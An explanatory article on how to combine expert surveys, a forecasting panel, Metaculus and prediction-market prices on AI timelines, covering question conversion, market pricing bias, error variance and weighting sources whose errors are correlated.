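# Combining expert surveys and prediction markets on AI timelines when their errors are correlated

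## AI timeline surveys, prediction markets and the idea of a forecast error

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The forecasts come from surveys of experts, from websites that pool the predictions of volunteers, and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Their dates differ by many years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, reports that AI researchers in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In February 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus, answering a different question, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033.

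Someone who needs one forecast can combine several sources, each a single input such as a survey's median answer or a market price. Averaging often helps because some sources will be too early and others too late, so their errors partly cancel. Less of the error cancels when the sources are wrong in the same direction. AI forecasters watch the same models come out and read the same reports, so how much averaging helps is an open question.

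### Who answers, and what being right earns them

The longest-running source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace leads at the research project AI Impacts. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's team wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI research venues, and 15% took part. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average and expected human-level AI sooner, so a higher response rate would probably have made the survey's forecast dates somewhat earlier.

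AI Impacts has paid respondents around $50 for roughly 15 minutes of their time, regardless of how accurate their forecasts turn out to be. Most respondents have no practice at forecasting, and Grace recommends treating their answers as rough estimates. Her team tests how much the wording matters by asking some people for the probability of a milestone by a given year and others for the year at which a given probability is reached. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years, even when the milestone's definition stays the same.

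The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in the summer of 2025 and polls its members every month. It surveys AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who are selected for their record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Many of the same people answer repeatedly, so the institute can track how their views change. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the first wave and in the eighth, nine months later. Both groups had raised the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts.

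It is less obvious what counts as a correct forecast on LEAP than on the other sources. For its AGI question, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so panelists are predicting their colleagues' opinions as well as technology. On some other LEAP questions, panelists predict what share of the panel will give a certain answer, and these forecasts are easy to misread. For example, the average expert thought that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid" progress scenario. The institute's report at first presented this figure as an unqualified probability, according to a correction recorded in a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel.

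Metaculus publishes crowd forecasts. Anyone can register, submit a probability or a range of dates, and revise it at any time. The site scores forecasters when a question resolves and ranks them by accuracy. Forecasters don't trade, and most questions involve no money. People usually quote the Community Prediction, which according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* aggregates the forecasts of everyone on the site. The one for AGI is based on nearly 2,000 responses. 80,000 Hours suspects that these come from people with an unusual interest in AI, and notes that skill at near-term political questions may not carry over to a novel technology decades away.

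Traders in a prediction market try to make a profit. A contract on Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, or on Polymarket, where traders use cryptocurrency, pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 24 cents therefore implies a probability of roughly 24%. A trader who believes the true chance is 30% expects to gain six cents per contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Manifold works in much the same way but uses play money, so good traders there gain little besides reputation on the site. Market prices can change at any hour, whereas the last ESPAI was published almost two years after it was conducted.

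### Dated readings from each source

The readings below are listed from newest to oldest. The two ESPAI rows from 2023 use the survey's own milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when all occupations are fully automatable.

| Source | Date | Milestone | Reading |
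|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus, from 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AGI by a four-part test that includes robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
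| Manifold | 2025 | AI able to do any intellectual task a person can | 47% before 2028, 57% before 2029 |
| Polymarket | 2025 | OpenAI announces AGI during 2025 | 27% |
| Kalshi | 2025 | OpenAI announces AGI during 2025 | 24% |
| ESPAI 2024, from Todd | December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 50% by about 2054 |
| ESPAI 2023, from Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
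| ESPAI 2023, from Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | FAOL | 50% by 2116 |

The milestones in these rows differ too much to average as they stand. The years in the two LEAP rows also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. LEAP's experts give that an 80% chance, and if it happens, a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2050, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The year by which they give AGI an overall 50% chance therefore falls between 2050 and 2065.

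Another difficulty is that the forecasts are old. The Kalshi and Polymarket contracts covered a year that has ended, and a market price from 2025 shows only what traders believed then. Even the LEAP and Metaculus figures predate an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down. In August, the most bullish member of the team had given even odds of it arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, surveyed the wider reaction in mid-November and found many people revising their timelines because of the same METR report. New LEAP and Metaculus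 forecasts would probably give earlier dates than the ones above.

### Error, bias, variance and correlation

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome. For dates, a positive error means the forecaster expected the event later than it happened. The mathematics row in the table already appears to have a positive error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar award, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution stands, the surveyed researchers' median of about 2054 has an error of +28 years, even though more than a thousand people took the survey. In a large group, the mistakes peculiar to each person largely cancel out, but the mistake they share remains, and surveying another thousand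 of the same kind of researcher would not remove it.

Averaging two forecasts helps when their errors offset each other. Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, predict the date of a milestone that arrives in 2030. If Anna says 2027 and Ben says 2033, their errors are −3 and +3 years, and the average of their dates is exactly right. If both say 2033, the average is also three years late. Each forecaster is off by three years in both cases, so the size of their individual errors does not distinguish one case from the other.

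An observer cannot determine from one milestone whether Anna and Ben usually miss together or did so once by chance. The observer needs their errors over many questions and a few standard quantities to describe those errors.

Bias is a forecaster's average error. If Ben's dates are three years late on average, his bias is +3. Sources share a bias when their average errors are all in the same direction, and no weighted average of the sources removes it. Error variance measures how widely a forecaster's errors scatter around the bias, and is the average squared difference between each error and the bias. The average squared error, a common measure of overall accuracy, equals the bias squared plus the variance. A forecaster who is always three years late has an average squared error of 9. So does a forecaster who is three years early half the time and three years late the other half, but this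 second forecaster has no bias.

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly two forecasters' errors move together:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{average of } (e_A - b_A)(e_B - b_B)}{\sigma_A \, \sigma_B}$$

Here $e_A$ and $e_B$ are Anna's and Ben's errors on the same question, $b_A$ and $b_B$ are their biases, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the square roots of their error variances. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Suppose Anna's errors on four milestones are +3, +3, −3 and −3 years. Her bias is zero and her average squared error is 9. Only the order of Ben's errors changes between rows of the next table, so he is equally accurate in every row.

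| Ben's errors | Correlation with Anna's | Errors of their average | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −3, +3, +3 | −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| +3, −3, +3, −3 | 0 | +3, 0, 0, −3 | 4.5 |
| +3, +3, −3, −3 | 1 | +3, +3, −3, −3 | 9 |

Averaging Ben's forecast with Anna's, instead of using Anna's alone, halves the average squared error if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation is 1, including Ben's forecast doesn't reduce the error at all, however accurate he is.

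Shared bias and correlation are easy to confuse because both can make two forecasters miss in the same direction. If Anna and Ben were both exactly three years late on every milestone, their errors would not vary, and the correlation formula would divide zero by zero. Averaging their forecasts would not help either, but once the pattern was known, subtracting three years would correct them. Correlated errors centered on zero cannot be corrected this way, because nobody knows beforehand whether the next one will be early or late. Shared bias and correlation are hard to tell apart for AI milestones, since a single miss of 28 years could come from a bias AI researchers share or from a failure to foresee one unusual burst of progress. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

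Many of the forecasts that people combine are probabilities, and their error is usually measured by the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Manifold's 47% for AGI before 2028 will score $(0.47-1)^2$, or about 0.28, if AGI arrives in time and about 0.22 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

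Two people forecasting a date can miss on opposite sides, as Anna and Ben did in 2030, but two people giving probabilities for a yes-or-no question cannot. If the event happens, every probability below 100% was too low. Averaging can still help. If one forecaster says 90% and another says 50% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while the squared error of their average forecast, 70%, is 0.09. The average forecast does better than the two forecasters do on average, but worse than the better one. Over many questions, the benefit of averaging depends on whether the two make their large errors on the same questions.

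Sarma and colleagues observe that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They treat these as independent methods and argue that the agreement strengthens the signal, though they add that all of them share significant limitations. Their argument holds only to the extent that the methods are independent. If researchers, panelists and traders all moved because of the same few model releases and reports, their agreement carries less information than the number of sources suggests, and a misleading report would introduce errors into all their forecasts.

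## Putting survey answers and market prices on the same question and scale

Forecasts have to answer the same question before anyone can average them. ESPAI respondents give pairs of years and probabilities, LEAP panelists name years on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, and traders produce a price. All three can be converted to the probability that one defined milestone arrives by one chosen date, such as the end of 2050, but the conversion adds assumptions that the respondents and traders did not make.

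### Fitting a curve to survey answers

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would be until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They asked the other half for the probability within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Few of these answers concern the exact date that a market or another survey uses, so they fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and use it to estimate the probability for that date.

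They use the gamma distribution, whose curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. The probability that the milestone arrives within $t$ years is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}} \int_0^t x^{k-1} e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

Here $k$ controls the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it along the time axis, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. For each respondent, a computer searches for the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the curve.

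In 2023, the median answers among people who received fixed probabilities were a 10% chance of HLMI arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. For a respondent who gave these three answers, a gamma curve with $k = 1.5$ and $\theta = 16.9$ years is a close fit, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at the same points. The curve also gives a probability of about 16% after seven years, in the fall of 2030, a date not among the respondent's answers.

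Other respondents fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can generally pass through two points but not three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 answers and found very poor fits for more than 15% of them. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The gap is ten percentage points, but the odds differ by a factor of 777. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly moved, so the choice of curve matters mainly for individual respondents.

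### Means, medians and the aggregate

The next step is to merge hundreds of curves into one. Grace's team takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski takes the median, and this choice matters more. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%.

ESPAI answers are lopsided in much the same way. For FAOL by 2040 or 2060, a large majority of respondents give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones, which pulls the mean well above the median. For FAOL by 2500, most respondents think it is nearly certain, but a skeptical minority pulls the mean below the median. The median curve therefore starts lower than the mean curve and later overtakes it. Someone comparing the survey with a market on 2030 will get a higher probability from the mean than from the median.

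Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work. The mean number of years respondents gave for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000, because a few people entered enormous numbers, while the median was 50. The median avoids this problem and gives the same curve whether taken across probabilities or years. Adamczewski chose it for that convenience, but has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

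The table compares the earlier method with his preferred analysis, which also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers.

| Milestone and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL median in the table is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace's team published, a trivial difference on a curve that doesn't reach 80% until 2843. In the bottom row, the 20% and 80% dates are 55 years apart, a narrower range than in either row above it. The researchers still disagreed widely, since the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

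### The 69 years between HLMI and FAOL

Question wording changes the date more than any of these statistical choices. The 2023 survey's 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart. Yet an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should already be able to do every job. The gap is unlikely to be an accident of one sample, because it was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in 2022.

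Grace and colleagues do not know why the HLMI and FAOL answers differ. The two questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL respondents first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job may have led them to give later dates for the automation of all jobs.

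The two groups' forecasts are closer than the 69-year gap between their 50% dates makes them look. Around 2050, the mean curves give HLMI slightly more than a 50% chance and FAOL about 20%, so they are about 30 percentage points apart. The FAOL curve rises so slowly that it takes many decades to gain those 30 points. This is a good reason to compare sources by their probabilities at a fixed date rather than by the year each reaches 50%.

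Even with identical definitions, the answer format affects the forecast. Respondents asked for the year at fixed probabilities put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, and those asked for the probability by fixed years put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

Adamczewski regards HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and gives them equal weight. He worries that people will otherwise quote whichever number suits them, and he has some evidence for this, since six of the seven papers he found that cited either result reported only HLMI. Merging them makes sense for a headline, but the merged median of 2073 is not an answer to either question. When combining the survey with other sources, it is better to start from the milestone closer to the target and use the other to judge how much the wording could matter.

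### LEAP's conditional dates

LEAP asks how likely most panelists are to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this will happen if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI here as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

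To get an unconditional probability, multiply the two parts:

$$P(\text{by year } t) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by year } t \mid \text{before 2100})$$

Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75% by 0.8 gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An overall probability of 50% is halfway between the last two, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median at about 2057. The superforecasters' answers work out to 40% by 2047.

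These products are approximations because the median of a set of products is not always the product of the medians. The table shows three invented panelists.

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 80% | 79% |
| Second | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Third | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, while the median panelist's overall probability is 24%. The accurate method is to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median, which requires the individual responses. The real gap could be smaller than in this example, or in the opposite direction.

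Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, construct LEAP's "median expert" by taking the median of everyone's 25th percentiles, then separately the median of everyone's 50th percentiles, and so on. The resulting range reflects how unsure a typical expert is, but leaves out most of the disagreement between experts. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's quartiles were 9% and 28%, while pooling all the experts' distributions into one gave quartiles of 7.3% and 34.6%. Across LEAP's first three waves, disagreement between people accounted for 51% of the total variation. The range from 2039 to 2065 is therefore probably too narrow to summarize what the whole panel believes about AGI.

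### Predicting the panel's opinion

LEAP asked panelists to predict what share of the panel will call AI progress "rapid" in 2030. The institute at first misreported this question, and after LEAP's first waves critics pointed out that a predicted share is not a probability. A panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of colleagues will choose "rapid" would give the same answer, 30%, as one who is 99% sure.

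The best answer also differs from the panelist's own probability of rapid progress. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is $0.3 \times 90\% + 0.7 \times 10\%$, or 34%. This is the best answer because the institute scores by squared error. If the penalty were proportional to the size of the miss, the best answer would be 10%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

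Researchers at the institute defended the question. They argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the institute can count a panel's votes and pay accuracy prizes based on the result. They also trust the panel's collective judgment more than any one member's. A panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful estimate of what the others will say. One of the researchers added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, so the criticism had no large effect on the results.

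Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of reward by randomly assigning some forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers and others to predict outcomes that the researchers could check. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group that was scored on neither task. This shows that the incentive can work, but it does not answer the critics' main complaint, which is that one number cannot separate what a panelist thinks about AI from what they think about the panel.

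The AGI question is better in one respect, because panelists give a probability rather than a share. However, it is the probability that a majority will agree AGI exists, which can differ from the probability that it does. If the panel would need two years to recognize AGI, a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 corresponds to a 40% chance of AGI by 2048. If the panel declared AGI too soon, the corresponding date would be later than 2050. The institute has planned monthly surveys only through 2028, so panelists who expect AGI in 2065 are guessing at the verdict of a panel that may no longer exist.

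### Market prices that nobody corrects

Market prices need a different adjustment, because a contract on a distant event ties up money for years. Suppose all traders believe the event has probability $p$ and could turn one dollar into $R$ dollars elsewhere by the time the contract resolves. At 4% a year for ten years, $R$ is $1.04^{10}$, or about 1.48. Call the market price $m$.

A trader who buys "yes" pays $m$ and expects to receive $p$. Investing the same money elsewhere would return $mR$, so the purchase is worthwhile only if $p > mR$, which means the price must be below $p/R$. A trader who buys "no" pays $1-m$ and expects to receive $1-p$. That is worthwhile only if $1-p > (1-m)R$, so the price must be above $1-(1-p)/R$. Between those two limits, neither side gains by trading:

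$$\frac{p}{R} \;\le\; m \;\le\; 1-\frac{1-p}{R}$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $R = 1.48$, the range is about 0.34 to 0.66. Even if everyone agreed that the chance of AGI within ten years is 50%, they would have no reason to push up a price of 38 cents. Page and Clemen (2013) prove the same condition in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, but they start with a given price and find the range of beliefs that keeps a trader out of the market.

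The next table gives the range for other probabilities and periods, again at 4% a year.

| True probability | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10–0.13 | 0.08–0.26 | 0.07–0.39 |
| 50% | 0.48–0.52 | 0.41–0.59 | 0.34–0.66 |
| 90% | 0.87–0.90 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.61–0.93 |

The range is $1 - 1/R$ wide whatever the true probability, but it is generally not centered on that probability. When the true probability is 10%, the price can be far too high without anyone correcting it, but only slightly too low. This is because a trader betting against an unlikely event has to lock up about 90 cents for years in the hope of gaining ten.

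Page and Clemen show that, under fairly general assumptions about what traders believe, this pushes prices towards 50%. They tested the prediction on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets that each lasted more than a month. Prices were reasonably accurate as probabilities when a market was close to ending, but significantly biased towards 50% when the end was far off. Their data come from prediction markets in general, and a contract on AGI in 2036 would be an extreme case of a distant end date.

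Someone combining forecasts needs to infer the probability from the price. Rearranging the two limits gives a range for $p$ from $1-(1-m)R$ to $mR$. A ten-year contract at 50 cents is compatible with any shared belief from 26% to 74%. The problem was minor for last year's contracts on an AGI announcement by OpenAI, because a price of 24 cents with a year to run would have been compatible with probabilities between 21% and 25%.

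The range applies if traders hold their contracts to the end, but they can sell earlier. A trader who expects next year's AI models to change people's minds may buy a ten-year contract and wait only one year for the profit. The option to sell early narrows the range, provided someone is willing to buy at the new price.

Traders' need for cash can also move a price by itself. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* attributes the above-zero price of a Polymarket contract on the Second Coming to some traders buying "yes" because they expected "no" holders to want their cash back later in the year and to pay to exit early. Such a contract gives a rough estimate of $R$. If "yes" on an impossible event costs 3 cents with a year to go, "no" costs 97 cents and is certain to pay a dollar, so traders are passing up a return of about 3%.

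Kalshi and Polymarket have started to pay interest on open positions, which Polymarket says it does to make long-term pricing accurate. Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* expresses the hope that interest will correct the bias Page and Clemen found. It will do so fully only for traders who would otherwise have earned the same rate. If the platform pays 4% but a trader expects 8% from shares, the relevant factor over ten years is $(1.08/1.04)^{10}$, or 1.46, and the range is almost as wide as before. The platform also may not pay interest on the particular contract, which is worth checking.

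Manifold users cannot put their play money into shares or a savings account, so they give up no interest or investment returns by betting it. A commenter on *Don't interpret prediction market prices as probabilities*, who founded a real-money prediction market in 2004, argues that virtual currencies work much better for this reason. However, a Manifold user who puts play money into a market on 2036 still cannot use it on questions that resolve next month. Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, so their forecasts need no correction for tied-up money.

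### Announcements, thin trading and the value of a dollar

Paying traders interest doesn't fix the problem of a contract that resolves on the wrong event. The 2025 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket would have paid out if OpenAI had announced AGI, whether or not it had built it. OpenAI could have announced AGI early for publicity, and that possibility would make the price too high as a forecast of AGI. The price would be too low if traders expected OpenAI to stay silent about building AGI or a competitor to build it first. To use such a price, a forecaster has to estimate how often the announcement and the achievement would coincide.

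In a thinly traded market, the latest price may be days old or reflect one person's small order. If the best offer to buy is 40 cents and the best offer to sell is 52, we know little more than that nobody present wants to trade between those prices. The midpoint is usually a better estimate than the last trade, and half the gap between the offers is a crude measure of its uncertainty.

AGI could also change what money is worth to the people betting on it. Someone who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or to end civilization, has little use for a payout that arrives only if AGI does. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI may buy the contract as insurance and pay more than they think it is worth. Let $v$ be the value of a dollar in a world with AGI relative to a dollar in a world without it. Ignoring the delay, a "yes" contract gains $1-m$ with probability $p$ and loses $m$ otherwise,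 so a trader is indifferent when

$$p\,v\,(1-m) = (1-p)\,m, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{m}{1-m} = v\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds implied by the price are the true odds multiplied by $v$. If dollars are worth half as much after AGI, a 50% probability produces a price of 33 cents. If they are worth twice as much, it produces a price of 67 cents. Nobody has a good estimate of $v$ for AGI, and it surely varies between traders. If $v$ is above 1 for most traders, or below 1 for most of them, all real-money markets on AGI will be biased in the same direction.

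### Counting leftover mismatch as error variance

Some mismatch will remain after these conversions. HLMI includes physical work and LEAP's definition of AGI does not. Metaculus requires robotics, which makes its test harder than many definitions of AGI, but 80,000 Hours notes that it includes nothing about working independently over long periods or having new scientific ideas, which makes it easier. A forecaster can subtract the part of the mismatch whose direction and size are roughly known. The rest goes into the source's error variance:

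$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{forecast}} + \sigma^2_{\text{definition}} + \sigma^2_{\text{age}}$$

The first term covers the source's errors on its own question when the forecast was new. The formula assumes the three kinds of error are unrelated.

In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) object that the usual margin of error in election polls covers only random sampling error. They propose a total margin based on the largest plausible mean squared error, which also counts problems such as people not responding. The confidence band around ESPAI's curve has the same limitation. It narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people took part, not because their predictions had converged. The band shows how precisely the survey measured average opinion, so a forecaster who used it as the error variance would give the survey far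 too much weight.

Suppose a forecaster wants to convert the 2023 HLMI date into a date for LEAP's kind of AGI. If physical tasks add anywhere from 0 to 12 years to the HLMI date, with every value equally likely, the forecaster subtracts the average of 6 years. The variance of a uniform range is its width squared divided by 12, so the difference in definitions adds a variance of 12 years², equivalent to a typical error of about 3.5 years. The two versions of the HLMI question gave 17 and 34 years, each 8.5 years from their midpoint, which suggests adding a further 72 years² for the form of the answer.

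The shifts between earlier rounds are a guide to how much error the survey's age adds. The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The squares of those shifts sum to 170 over about seven years, or 24 squared years for each year of age. The 2023 survey is now three years old, so its age adds about 73. The three additions total 157 squared years, or a typical error of 12.5 years. This excludes any mistake the researchers made about AI in 2023.

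The age estimate rests on only two shifts, and it should be smaller for nearer milestones. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% dates for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average, compared with 13 years for HLMI. But near-term forecasts can go out of date quickly. LEAP's experts predicted this spring that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

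Adding variance to a source lowers its weight but doesn't change its date. That is appropriate if old forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. According to Todd, most AI forecasts of the past 18 months underestimated progress, so an old survey's date is probably too late. A forecaster who believes this should first move the date earlier, then add variance for the uncertainty about how far to move it.

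## Weighting sources by error variance and correlation

How much extra variance lowers a source's weight depends on the other sources' error variances and on how strongly all the errors correlate. The formulas are more than fifty years old and take a few lines to derive. Most mistakes come from entering the wrong numbers, partly because people use "variance" for three different quantities.

### Disagreement, width and error variance

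The variance of survey answers around the group's average measures how much respondents disagree, while the width of a single forecaster's distribution shows how unsure that person is. ESPAI's range of 1% to 60% for 2048 reflects disagreement, and LEAP's range from 2039 to 2065 reflects the width of a typical expert's distribution. Error variance is calculated by comparing forecasts with outcomes, and it is the only one of the three that should set the weights.

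Disagreement is a particularly bad substitute. For any group of forecasts $f_i$ with average $\bar f$, and an outcome $x$,

$$(\bar f - x)^2 = \text{average of } (f_i - x)^2 \; - \; \text{average of } (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their disagreement. For the earlier forecasts of 90% and 50%, the disagreement is $0.2^2$, or 0.04, which is the gap between their average squared error of 0.13 and the mean forecast's 0.09. If the respondents to two surveys are equally accurate as individuals, the survey with more disagreement has the more accurate average, so it would be a mistake to lower its weight because its respondents disagree.

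In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US poll with about 40 participants. They found that its forecasters disagree more about inflation than about economic growth, and that averaging their forecasts removes a larger share of the error for inflation.

The width of a forecast is a better guide to error variance, because a well-calibrated forecaster's stated uncertainty matches the size of their errors. But using it to set weights rewards overconfidence. Someone who halves the width of their distribution without learning anything new cuts its variance to a quarter, which would quadruple their weight relative to everyone else's if weights are inversely proportional to variance.

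### Two sources with independent errors

Suppose two unbiased sources have error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and their errors are uncorrelated. The combined forecast puts weight $w$ on the first source and $1-w$ on the second. Its error is $w e_1 + (1-w) e_2$, which has variance

$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2$$

This is smallest where its slope with respect to $w$ is zero, which means $w\sigma_1^2 = (1-w)\sigma_2^2$. Solving for $w$ gives

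$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2} = \frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

For any number of sources with independent errors, each source's weight is proportional to one divided by its error variance. A source whose typical error is twice as large as another's gets a quarter of the other's weight. With two sources, the combined variance is $1/(1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2)$, which is lower than either source's own.

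For the 2023 ESPAI, the allowances for definition, answer format and age came to 157 squared years. Suppose a forecaster combines the survey with a source whose typical error is eight years, a variance of 64, and treats the errors as independent. The survey's weight is then $64/(157+64)$, or 29%. Ignoring the survey's age of three years would remove 73 from the 157 and raise the weight to 43%. Both weights are too high, because the 157 excludes the researchers' own mistakes about AI.

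### Two sources with correlated errors

Correlation adds a term to the combined variance:

$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Setting the slope to zero again gives the weight on the first source and the variance that remains:

$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2} \qquad\quad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

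The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. The covariance of their errors, $\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$, is the errors' correlation multiplied by their standard deviations.

Suppose a market has a typical error of four years and a survey has a typical error of five. For a given correlation, the weights depend only on the ratio of these errors, so we can set $\sigma_1 = 1$ and $\sigma_2 = 1.25$. The next table shows the best weights at several correlations. Its last column gives the combined date if the market implies 2032 and the survey implies 2037.

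| Correlation | Weight on market | Weight on survey | Cut in variance, compared with market alone | Combined date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 39% | 2034.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 27% | 2033.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 11% | 2033.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 2032.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | −0.40 | 5% | 2030.0 |
| 0.95 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 19% | 2027.0 |

Adding the survey to the market loses most of its benefit once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5. When the errors are independent, a plain average of the two dates has 36% less variance than the market alone, nearly as good as the best weights achieve. The reduction falls to 5% at a correlation of 0.5, and above about 0.58 the plain average is less accurate than the market alone. The best weights are never less accurate than the market alone, because they can put all the weight on the market.

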